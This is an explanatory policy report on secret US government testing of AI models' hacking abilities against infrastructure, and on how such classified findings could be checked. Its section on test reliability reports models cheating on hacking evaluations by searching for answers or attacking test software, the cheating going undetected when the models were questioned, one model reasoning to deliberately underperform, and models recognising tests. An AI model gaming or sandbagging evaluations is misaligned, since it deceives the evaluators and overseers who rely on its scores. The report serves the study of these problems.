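# Oversight of classified government assessments of AI threats to infrastructure

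## How the United States tests AI models in secret

Since the summer of 2026, the United States government has run secret tests of how well the most advanced AI models can hack computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the work. The tests are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and depend on the willingness of AI companies to hand over models before releasing them. The government keeps secret both the contents of the tests and the score at which a model counts as a concern, and it publishes little of what it finds.

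Power grids, water plants and transport networks run on control software that is often old and slow to repair. A fault in it can injure large numbers of people or cut off their services. An AI model that quickly finds and exploits such faults could let a small group attempt attacks that used to require a well-funded team, often working for a state.

Private companies and local authorities run most of this infrastructure. Few of their staff can read secret findings, but these operators may still have to spend money because of them.

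### What "classified" means

Classified information is information that the government formally marks and restricts because its release could damage national security. Most of the rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The order sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

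Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate the power can make that first decision. The official must find that the government owns, produced or controls the information, that it falls within one of eight subject areas, and that its release could cause damage the official can identify or describe. One of the eight areas is the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security, so a finding that a model can break into a grid operator's network easily falls within it. Overclassification occurs when an official classifies information that fails the legal test, or classifies information at too high a level.

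Everyone else who works with the material only applies its existing markings to new documents. An analyst who copies a Secret test result into a new memo has to mark the memo Secret as well. Most classified documents get their classification this way, so one early decision about a set of tests can determine the classification of years of later reports.

To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is an official finding that the government may trust that person with information up to a given level. The holder of the information must also agree that the person needs it for an official task, a condition called need to know. A professor of computer security with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot see the NSA's test results unless the agency agrees that the professor needs them for such a task.

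The government also withholds much unclassified material, such as companies' trade secrets and drafts that officials are still debating. Nobody needs a clearance to read these documents, but they are not released to the public. Anyone checking a claim about AI testing should ask early whether a missing document is classified or merely withheld, because an official who withholds an unclassified document has made no formal finding that its release would harm national security, and the ways of obtaining it are different.

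### Testing before the order

Federal testing of AI models started in a civilian agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the press still called it CAISI in December 2026.

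The center had access to models through agreements that had no statutory basis. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are among the most capable. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. At the same time, the center updated its terms with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

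The new agreements already allowed for secrecy. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that testers would work in classified environments and study versions of the models with safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many requests to attack a computer, so a test of the public version measures its refusals as well as its skill. Testing a version without the refusals shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model.

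CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations before the order. The public saw a handful, and the prominent ones were of Chinese models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, found that the company's models lagged in accuracy, security and cost.

In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the NSA and another Defense Department office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. The members were to develop new test methods, assess national security risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers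 play the attacker. Their remit covered nuclear, chemical and biological risks and critical infrastructure, as well as hacking.

Before June 2026, the chair was a civilian one, and the spy agency was one of several expert members. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out the center's responsibilities, including the voluntary agreements and the coordination of other agencies. That allowed the White House to rearrange all of it without asking Congress.

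### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The relevant part of the order is section 3, on what its heading calls secure frontier model deployment. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the system: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ("Department of War" is the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.) CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks. The three officials had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through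 the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

Their first job was to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. The government now uses a secret benchmark to measure hacking ability. The benchmark comes with a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order defines that term only by the threshold, which is set through a classified process.

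The NSA director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Defense Department. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, treats it in a third way, as the power to choose when to share assessments with developers and researchers. All three readings leave the decision with the NSA director, and in practice a covered frontier model is one that the director has found to cross the secret threshold. But the readings differ on how much the other agencies control. If the director only sets the threshold, any agency could be responsible for applying it to a given model.

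The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order elsewhere lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators who might receive such help.

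The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, though many accounts describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no timetable for the step from partners to public. It also has no rule for what happens if the testers haven't finished by day 30, or if they and the company disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised both problems two weeks after the signing, and noted that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump dropped out of concern for innovation. Thirty days is short for this work because testers may need to build realistic copies of industrial networks, give the model several kinds of tools, and repeat runs often enough to tell skill from luck.

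Developers get some protection for what they hand over, because access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. These terms are sensible because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a government store of model details and cyber-threat data would itself attract attackers. The terms also mean that a company's commercial secrets and the government's classified information end up in the same file, so an outside reviewer may need permission from both the company and the government.

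Finally, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This was a strong political promise, but legally it limits only what section 3 authorizes. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, so an official can still use another power to stop a model, as one did ten days after the signing.

### Which oversight duties the order contains

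The gaps in section 3 are as useful to know about as its contents for anyone who has to judge whether a finding was independently checked.

| Question | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|
| Whom must the NSA director consult? | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director, and others from the Defense Department "as appropriate" |
| Who outside government may see an assessment? | AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
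| Does Congress receive reports? | No provision |
| Must anyone publish the threshold, the results or an unclassified summary? | No provision |
| Must experts from outside the NSA repeat the tests? | No provision |
| Does an inspector general or other auditor review the process? | No provision |
| Does a developer receive reasons, or an appeal? | No provision |
| How often must the agencies revise the benchmark? | They must "maintain" it, with no schedule |

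The consultation duty is the only internal check, and everyone on the list works for the President. The mention of researchers has some promise because it would allow the NSA to show an assessment to cleared experts elsewhere, but it gives nobody a right to ask for one.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which includes the statutes under which inspectors general audit agencies and the intelligence committees of Congress receive reports. But the order does not require an audit or a report when the NSA designates a model or changes the threshold, so someone has to decide to start one. A company that thinks the NSA has scored its model wrongly cannot sue under the order, because section 5 gives no one an enforceable right.

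The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the national security agencies, including the NSA, to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA now judges how dangerous a model is while belonging to a group of customers with strong reasons to want that model early. This does not make its scores wrong, but an auditor would ordinarily examine such an arrangement first, and section 3 does not provide for an auditor.

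In July, the Congressional Research Service described other gaps to Congress. The program runs on existing appropriations, and it is unclear what resources are available for building a benchmark. Because the program is voluntary, its coverage could fall short if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to catch the risk. Because developers can decline, a government statement that it has found no covered model with a certain ability would apply only to the models it received.

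### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Those reports had been the public source of government test results. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's account of the Journal report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

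The instruction is not public. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the President's AI agenda involved "numerous agencies", which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible". He cited the Journal as his source, so his letter does not independently confirm the instruction. Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

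In November the Associated Press returned to the subject. Its story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to the summary in PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

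The phrase "stopped publishing" seems too broad. The center's publication list at NIST includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. It also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August; a joint piece with the British AI Security Institute; incident response practices; and a draft evaluation guide open for comment until February 2027. Either the halt was partial from the start or it was later relaxed.

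The surviving reports on Z.ai are also the easiest to check because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it, so a skeptical laboratory can repeat the government's tests without asking permission. Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased American model. The government's report is their only way to learn what testers found, but reports on these models are now the ones they are least likely to get.

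Officials reportedly told an agency to stop issuing a type of document that it had been issuing openly. None of the accounts describes this pause as a classification decision. Withholding documents this way requires no finding of damage to national security, and officials can end it with a phone call.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The clearest example so far of the government acting on an AI threat that outsiders could not examine came on June 12, 2026, before the classified benchmark existed.

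In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company at first gave it only to a limited group of organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. In the second week of June it released a more restricted public version, Claude Fable 5. Days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its power over exports of sensitive technology to direct Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that serves the public online has no quick way to sort its users by citizenship, so the whole public lost access.

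PBS News' *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) could report only that the administration had cited security concerns, which the Brennan Center called "vaguely specified". According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently told the government about a loophole that foreign adversaries might exploit in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on June 18 that Amazon had raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. This was probably the same tip that the Brennan Center described.

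Even if the loophole was real, an outside expert would need more than a phrase about security to judge whether suspending two models for all foreign nationals was proportionate. The expert would need to know whether a government tester had reproduced the loophole, how much useful hacking help it produced, whether rival models on the market gave the same help, and whether Anthropic could have fixed it in a few days.

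Secrecy also made it harder to rule out another explanation for the June directive. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Some observers wondered whether the June directive was motivated by the same dispute, which allies of the administration denied. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical piece from a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against the model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. That seems right. Outsiders could not have distinguished a sound technical finding from a grudge, and secrecy deprived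 the administration of its best means of showing which it was.

The directive changed how other companies behaved. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In this case the company at least told the public about the request, but the public did not learn what the government had found in the model or what had changed in the twelve days between.

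Critics from different political camps reached the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, reached essentially the same view, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Just Security, however, explained that a president cannot require permits for AI models without authority from a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. A formal licensing scheme would probably fail in court, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its product overnight may seek approval without one. Export control does rest on a statute, in which Congress exempted most decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court.

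### The NSA's part by December 2026

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown which models it covers and who may read it. Officials have since refused to produce key documents even after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as "classified".

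The public has only fragmentary information about the NSA's role. In late August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Without the names, outsiders cannot tell how much the voluntary program misses. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists critical infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers and religious organizations among the groups it is to consult. Clayton now speaks for the government on advanced AI, and his office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, the government's main tester of AI models.

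The fullest account is VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article published on December 6 and prompted by the NSA's sudden warning about encryption. VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

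This claim is important but weakly supported. VandeHei cites no source and gives no number, date, company or model. He attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, so they may not have come from the NSA or been based on a score on the classified benchmark. "Several" might also include cases that were already public. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the delayed GPT-5.6 could nearly account for it, in which case the claim adds almost nothing new. If it refers to other models, the government has been stopping AI products for months without anyone outside knowing the products existed.

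The word "rejected" is odd because section 3 gives the government no power to reject a model. A developer may show the government a model, wait up to 30 days and then go ahead. If a rejection holds, either the company gave way or officials used some other power, as the Commerce Department did in June with an export-control directive. Such a directive has a date and a legal basis, and a committee of Congress can demand it by name. If officials instead speak privately to a company after a bad test score, the score may be the only record.

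VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. That seems inconsistent with CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations and with the ten national laboratories in TRAINS, at least as of early 2026. If the claim were true, no other part of the government could repeat the NSA's tests and catch a mistake. But CAISI and the laboratories could do so if they still have their people and their access, and the obstacle would then be need-to-know restrictions.

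## Breaking a secret finding into parts that can be checked

The sentence "this model threatens infrastructure" combines five claims: that the model did something harmful in a test, that the test resembled real equipment, that the model adds to what attackers can already do, that the result would be serious, and that a score crossed a threshold. If one of them is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong. Few people can judge all five, because judging them requires different records and training.

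| Claim | What a checker should ask for | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did in the test | Logs of every run, the scoring rules, the tools and computing budget, the exact version of the model | AI evaluators and security testers |
| How far the test resembles real equipment | A list of the hardware and software in the replica, what it leaves out, and the access the model had at the start | Control engineers and plant staff |
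| What the model adds | Results on the same tasks for older models, freely available models, and people without AI | Experiment designers and analysts who track real attackers |
| How bad the result would be | How long the harm lasts, whom it affects, and what operators would do about it | Process and safety engineers |
| Whether it crossed a threshold | The written rule, its date, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Statisticians |

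### What the model did in the test

A program usually decides whether each run counts as a success, and these programs make mistakes. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, rechecked a public test with 1,507 tasks, each requiring a model to reproduce a known software flaw. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 of them, or 85.3%. In 89 of those passes it had apparently triggered a different flaw from the one in the task, and in another ten there was too little evidence to tell. Without these 99 passes, the score drops to 78.8%. An AI model made many of the judgments, which Ding and Wu say still need independent validation.

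The 89 passes matter less if the question is whether a model can break software at all, because a crash caused by the wrong flaw still counts. A checker needs to know which question the testers were asking.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute had checked for cheating attempted it in some runs of its hacking tests, such as by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software instead of the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating, so AISI's staff read the records of runs by hand before they publish a result.

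How evaluators score runs in which a model cheats can decide the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. These were not hacking tasks, but evaluators must make the same choice when they score hacking tests.

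Faults in testing or scoring can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which testers counted a refusal as a failure, left out a tool the model needed, or used a faulty scoring program. AISI once mistakenly set up a hacking test that no model could have solved, and the score alone would have made it look as if the models lacked the ability. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the full log of each run, including the instructions, every action and the grader's decision. If the NSA keeps such logs, a reviewer could find many of these faults without rerunning the test.

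### How hard the testers tried

A low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an early case in which Meta reported a 5% success rate on one group of hacking tasks. Google's Project Zero then reached 100% with simple changes to the software around the model.

The same thing happens with infrastructure. In *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on emulated equipment from electrical substations. GPT-5.1 completed 60.1% of the live tasks with ordinary tools and 98.1% with tools made for substation equipment. A determined attacker could presumably build such tools, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

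A model's score also depends on its computing budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task when it compares them over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit understates what they can do, and in its longer attack simulations recent models were still improving at 100 million tokens. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on a hard set of tasks. A checker should therefore ask for a plot of success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the reported score is too low. If it has flattened, more computing probably wouldn't change much, though better tools still might.

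A model might also hold back because it recognizes the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished tests from real use at rates well above chance, with effects on behavior that varied in size and direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognizing a test can raise or lower an estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The same paper cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

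Most of this evidence is about whether models behave well, and it is weaker evidence about hacking scores. There is some evidence of deliberate underperformance, though, including a run cited by Kirgis and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty for doing too well. I would treat test recognition as a smaller worry than poor tools for now, but AI researchers should search the logs for signs of it.

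### How far the test resembles real equipment

Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors, usually control the pumps and valves in a plant. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heaters and asked five AI models to hold the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds. The models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%) on the four controllers and in 30 of 60 (50%) on a software imitation of a controller.

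A test that used only the imitation would have overstated the danger from these models. But the models did worse on the real controllers mainly because they had trouble communicating with them. Once they could change something that affected the process, they did about as well on the real controllers as on the imitation. Better communication tools might close most of the gap, so an engineer who sees a low score on real equipment should check where the runs failed.

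AISI's attack simulations show that reporting only that a model failed a test can be misleading. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial site. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the model, which completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. An April finding that the model could not complete it would have been out of date within weeks.

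These simulations were also easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Good replicas of infrastructure are scarce. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs a detailed model of a water treatment plant for CISA, and in 2025 its researchers used Claude to re-create attacks on the plant model. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that neither Anthropic nor the laboratory could have done the work alone. A reviewer of a secret test may need the same mix of people.

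### What the model adds

Testers need a comparison group to measure what a model adds, because anyone with a search engine may already be able to carry out the same attack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomized trial for the research organization RAND with 157 people, half of whom had AI chatbots. The chatbots' effect on completing a whole attack was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest challenge, the chatbots raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical skills.

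RAND published that trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved all of the same challenges, each in under an hour and with little human help. The trial was a sound study of 2025 chatbots, but by the time it was published it was already a poor guide to the tools people could get.

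Evidence from real attacks is useful too. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. Claude identified a route toward the control system without being told to look for one, but failed to get in. Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, concluded that AI had greatly sped up known methods without adding new abilities against control systems. Faster attacks still add to the threat because they give defenders less time. A finding should specify whether the model gives attackers new abilities, makes them faster, or lets more people attempt an attack.

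### How bad the result would be

A model can change a setting in a plant without doing lasting harm. In 62 of the 240 runs on real controllers, Zhou and colleagues found that a model changed something relevant to the process but failed to hold the harmful state. Another 75 runs succeeded, but the experiment did not test damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant, or the response of human operators.

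An assessment that a model "could disrupt the water supply" is hard to check until it includes the number of people affected, the length of the disruption and the assumptions made about the operators. A water utility may have stored water, manual controls and staff who notice an odd reading, but it may also have one operator on duty at night. The people best placed to correct the assumptions work at utilities, and few of them have clearances.

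### Whether the score crossed a threshold: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, testers run a model 40 times on a replica of a water utility's control system. The model reaches its goal in 6 runs, or 15%, which is above the 10% threshold.

Forty runs leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result:

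$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 6 successes in 40 runs, the interval is about 7% to 29%. The 10% threshold lies inside this interval, so the result does not show whether the model's true rate is above the threshold. If the observed rate stayed at 15%, the testers would need about 140 runs to raise the lower end of the interval above 10%.

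A reviewer then reads the logs and finds that the scoring program wrongly counted two runs as successes. That leaves 4 of 40, or exactly 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 23%. The outcome may now depend on whether the rule was "above 10%" or "at least 10%". It also depends on whether officials compare the threshold with the observed score or require the whole interval to lie on one side of it. They should put both choices in writing before the test so that they can't later pick the reading that gives the answer they want.

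The formula assumes independent runs under the same conditions. It accounts for chance, but not for bad scoring or an unrealistic replica, so the true uncertainty is greater. Any public summary should give the interval along with the score.

An attacker may also try more than once. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that repeated attempts raised success rates considerably, with diminishing returns. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. At a real utility, the first failure might alert the staff, which would lower that figure. A threshold based on single runs therefore needs an explanation of how it relates to an actual attack.

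Officials can't determine from statistics where to put the threshold. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen warns that too narrow a definition would let dangerous models through untested, while too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to test them.

### Why both kinds of error stay hidden

If a model is wrongly assessed as safe, it can reach the market before defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. The opposite error can deny those defenders a useful tool and lead a small utility to spend money on the wrong repairs.

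Outsiders often catch such errors by repeating the work. Ding and Wu could recheck CyberGym because its tasks are public. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of tests should ideally be open to such inspection. Outsiders cannot inspect the classified benchmark, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no outside experts can catch the NSA's mistakes.

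If a secret test wrongly finds a model safe, the company releases it as planned, and the public may never learn that the test took place. A later attack could expose the mistake, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attack reports rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI. If the test wrongly finds the model dangerous, the company may hold it back, and outsiders can't try it. Officials may then take the absence of attacks as proof that they were right.

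Reviewers can add to the problem by checking only the alarming results. In the water utility example, the reviewer found two false successes and lowered the score to 4 of 40, or 10%. If one of the failed runs had ended because the replica crashed, excluding it would raise the score to 4 of 39, or 10.3%, which is above the threshold again. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the failed runs and of the tests on models that the agency cleared.

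## Deciding what must stay secret, and what too much secrecy costs

Reviewers can use logs, scoring rules and records of failed runs only if they have access to them. For a government test, that access depends first on what officials have classified and whether they had legal grounds to classify it.

### The legal test

Executive Order 13526, whose text is in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, has governed classification since 2010. As of December 2026, no later president appears to have replaced it, but anyone relying on a particular clause should check the Federal Register for amendments.

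To classify information, an official must show that the government owns or controls it, that it falls within a listed subject area, and that disclosing it could cause identifiable damage to national security. Information that someone else produced for the government counts as owned or controlled by the government.

The subject areas rarely prevent officials from classifying an AI test, since they also include cryptology and scientific or technological matters related to national security. The damage condition is harder to meet. The order defines damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations, so an AI company's lost sales would not be enough. An official should be able to explain what a particular page would let an adversary do that they couldn't do otherwise.

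An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is about the level, the lower level applies. The official must also set a date or event that ends the classification, usually within 10 years and, with few exceptions, within 25. For a software flaw, that event could be the vendor's release of a patch.

Authors must mark which portions of a document are secret. If those portions are small, then under the order officials must, whenever practicable, put them in a separate addendum or write a version that more people can read. If a report has forty pages on methods and three pages of working attack code, officials should therefore normally withhold only the three pages.

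The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An official could not lawfully classify a good test result to stop a small AI company from advertising it. But these bans depend on the official's purpose. A log showing that the NSA's scoring program miscounted may also contain a working exploit, and an official may classify the log because of the exploit. Someone who suspects a bad motive would struggle to prove it, and the order creates no right enforceable in court.

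Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the test, such as a ranking of publicly known flaws by how reliably a model exploits them. They may classify a document even after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, if a senior official is personally involved. An agency that is withholding an unclassified report on an AI model could therefore classify it after a journalist requests it.

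### Results from a company's own tests

Much of what the government knows about AI models comes from the companies that build them. Suppose a company tests its own unreleased model on its own computers, with tasks its staff wrote. The government didn't commission the results and doesn't own or control them, so on the natural reading of the order, no official can classify them. If the company sends the NSA a report, the agency controls its copy and may classify it, along with anything the agency writes about the report, but the company's original stays outside the classification system.

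The answer changes if the company ran the test under a government contract, because it produced the results for the government. It also changes if the company used the government's secret tasks, since a log of the model's attempts would reveal those tasks. Staff who accept clearances sign agreements not to disclose what they learn from the government, which can make it hard for them to safely discuss even their own earlier findings.

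Under one clause of the order, contractors and grantees who produce information they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Leading AI companies have government contracts, so an official might try to apply this clause to all their research. That reading would be strained, because the order defines "information" to include only material that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government.

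Some statutes extend secrecy to private work. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapon design data no matter who produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government impose secrecy on a private patent application. No equivalent appears to exist for a company's research into hacking or mathematics, so officials who want such research kept secret have to persuade the company or find another legal power, such as export control.

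### The case for a secret benchmark

A realistic hacking test contains material that no responsible tester would publish. Some tasks include a working attack or enough detail about a real flaw to build one, and a faithful replica of a utility's network would show an intruder how the real network is laid out. Hickok (2026) criticizes the arrangement in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but she accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

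Publishing the test tasks would also make the scores unreliable. Once tasks are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score higher by reproducing a solution from that data. If a score above a threshold triggers a government review, a company that wants to avoid one could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its hacking skill on others. This would lower the score without making the model safer.

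Unrepaired flaws are another reason for secrecy. In Ferren and Nguyen, Ferren describes Executive Order 14409 as an attempt to give defenders a head start. He points out that finding flaws is often easier for defenders than patching them consistently, which remains an unsolved problem, particularly for open-source projects and poorly funded operators such as water plants. If the government announced that a model could reliably break a certain controller, attackers could start work the same day. A plant might have to wait months for a scheduled shutdown before it could install a fix, and some old equipment can't be fixed at all.

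Even a bare score can be sensitive. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which company's model is worth stealing, and a comparison with the NSA's own hackers would reveal how good those hackers are.

### The encryption findings of 2026

Starting in the summer of 2026, the government and several AI companies kept a technical finding from the public for months.

The finding concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can read. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. Two older families of it, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect much of the world's web traffic and many remote connections to industrial equipment. A large quantum computer could reverse the calculations behind both, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

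VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

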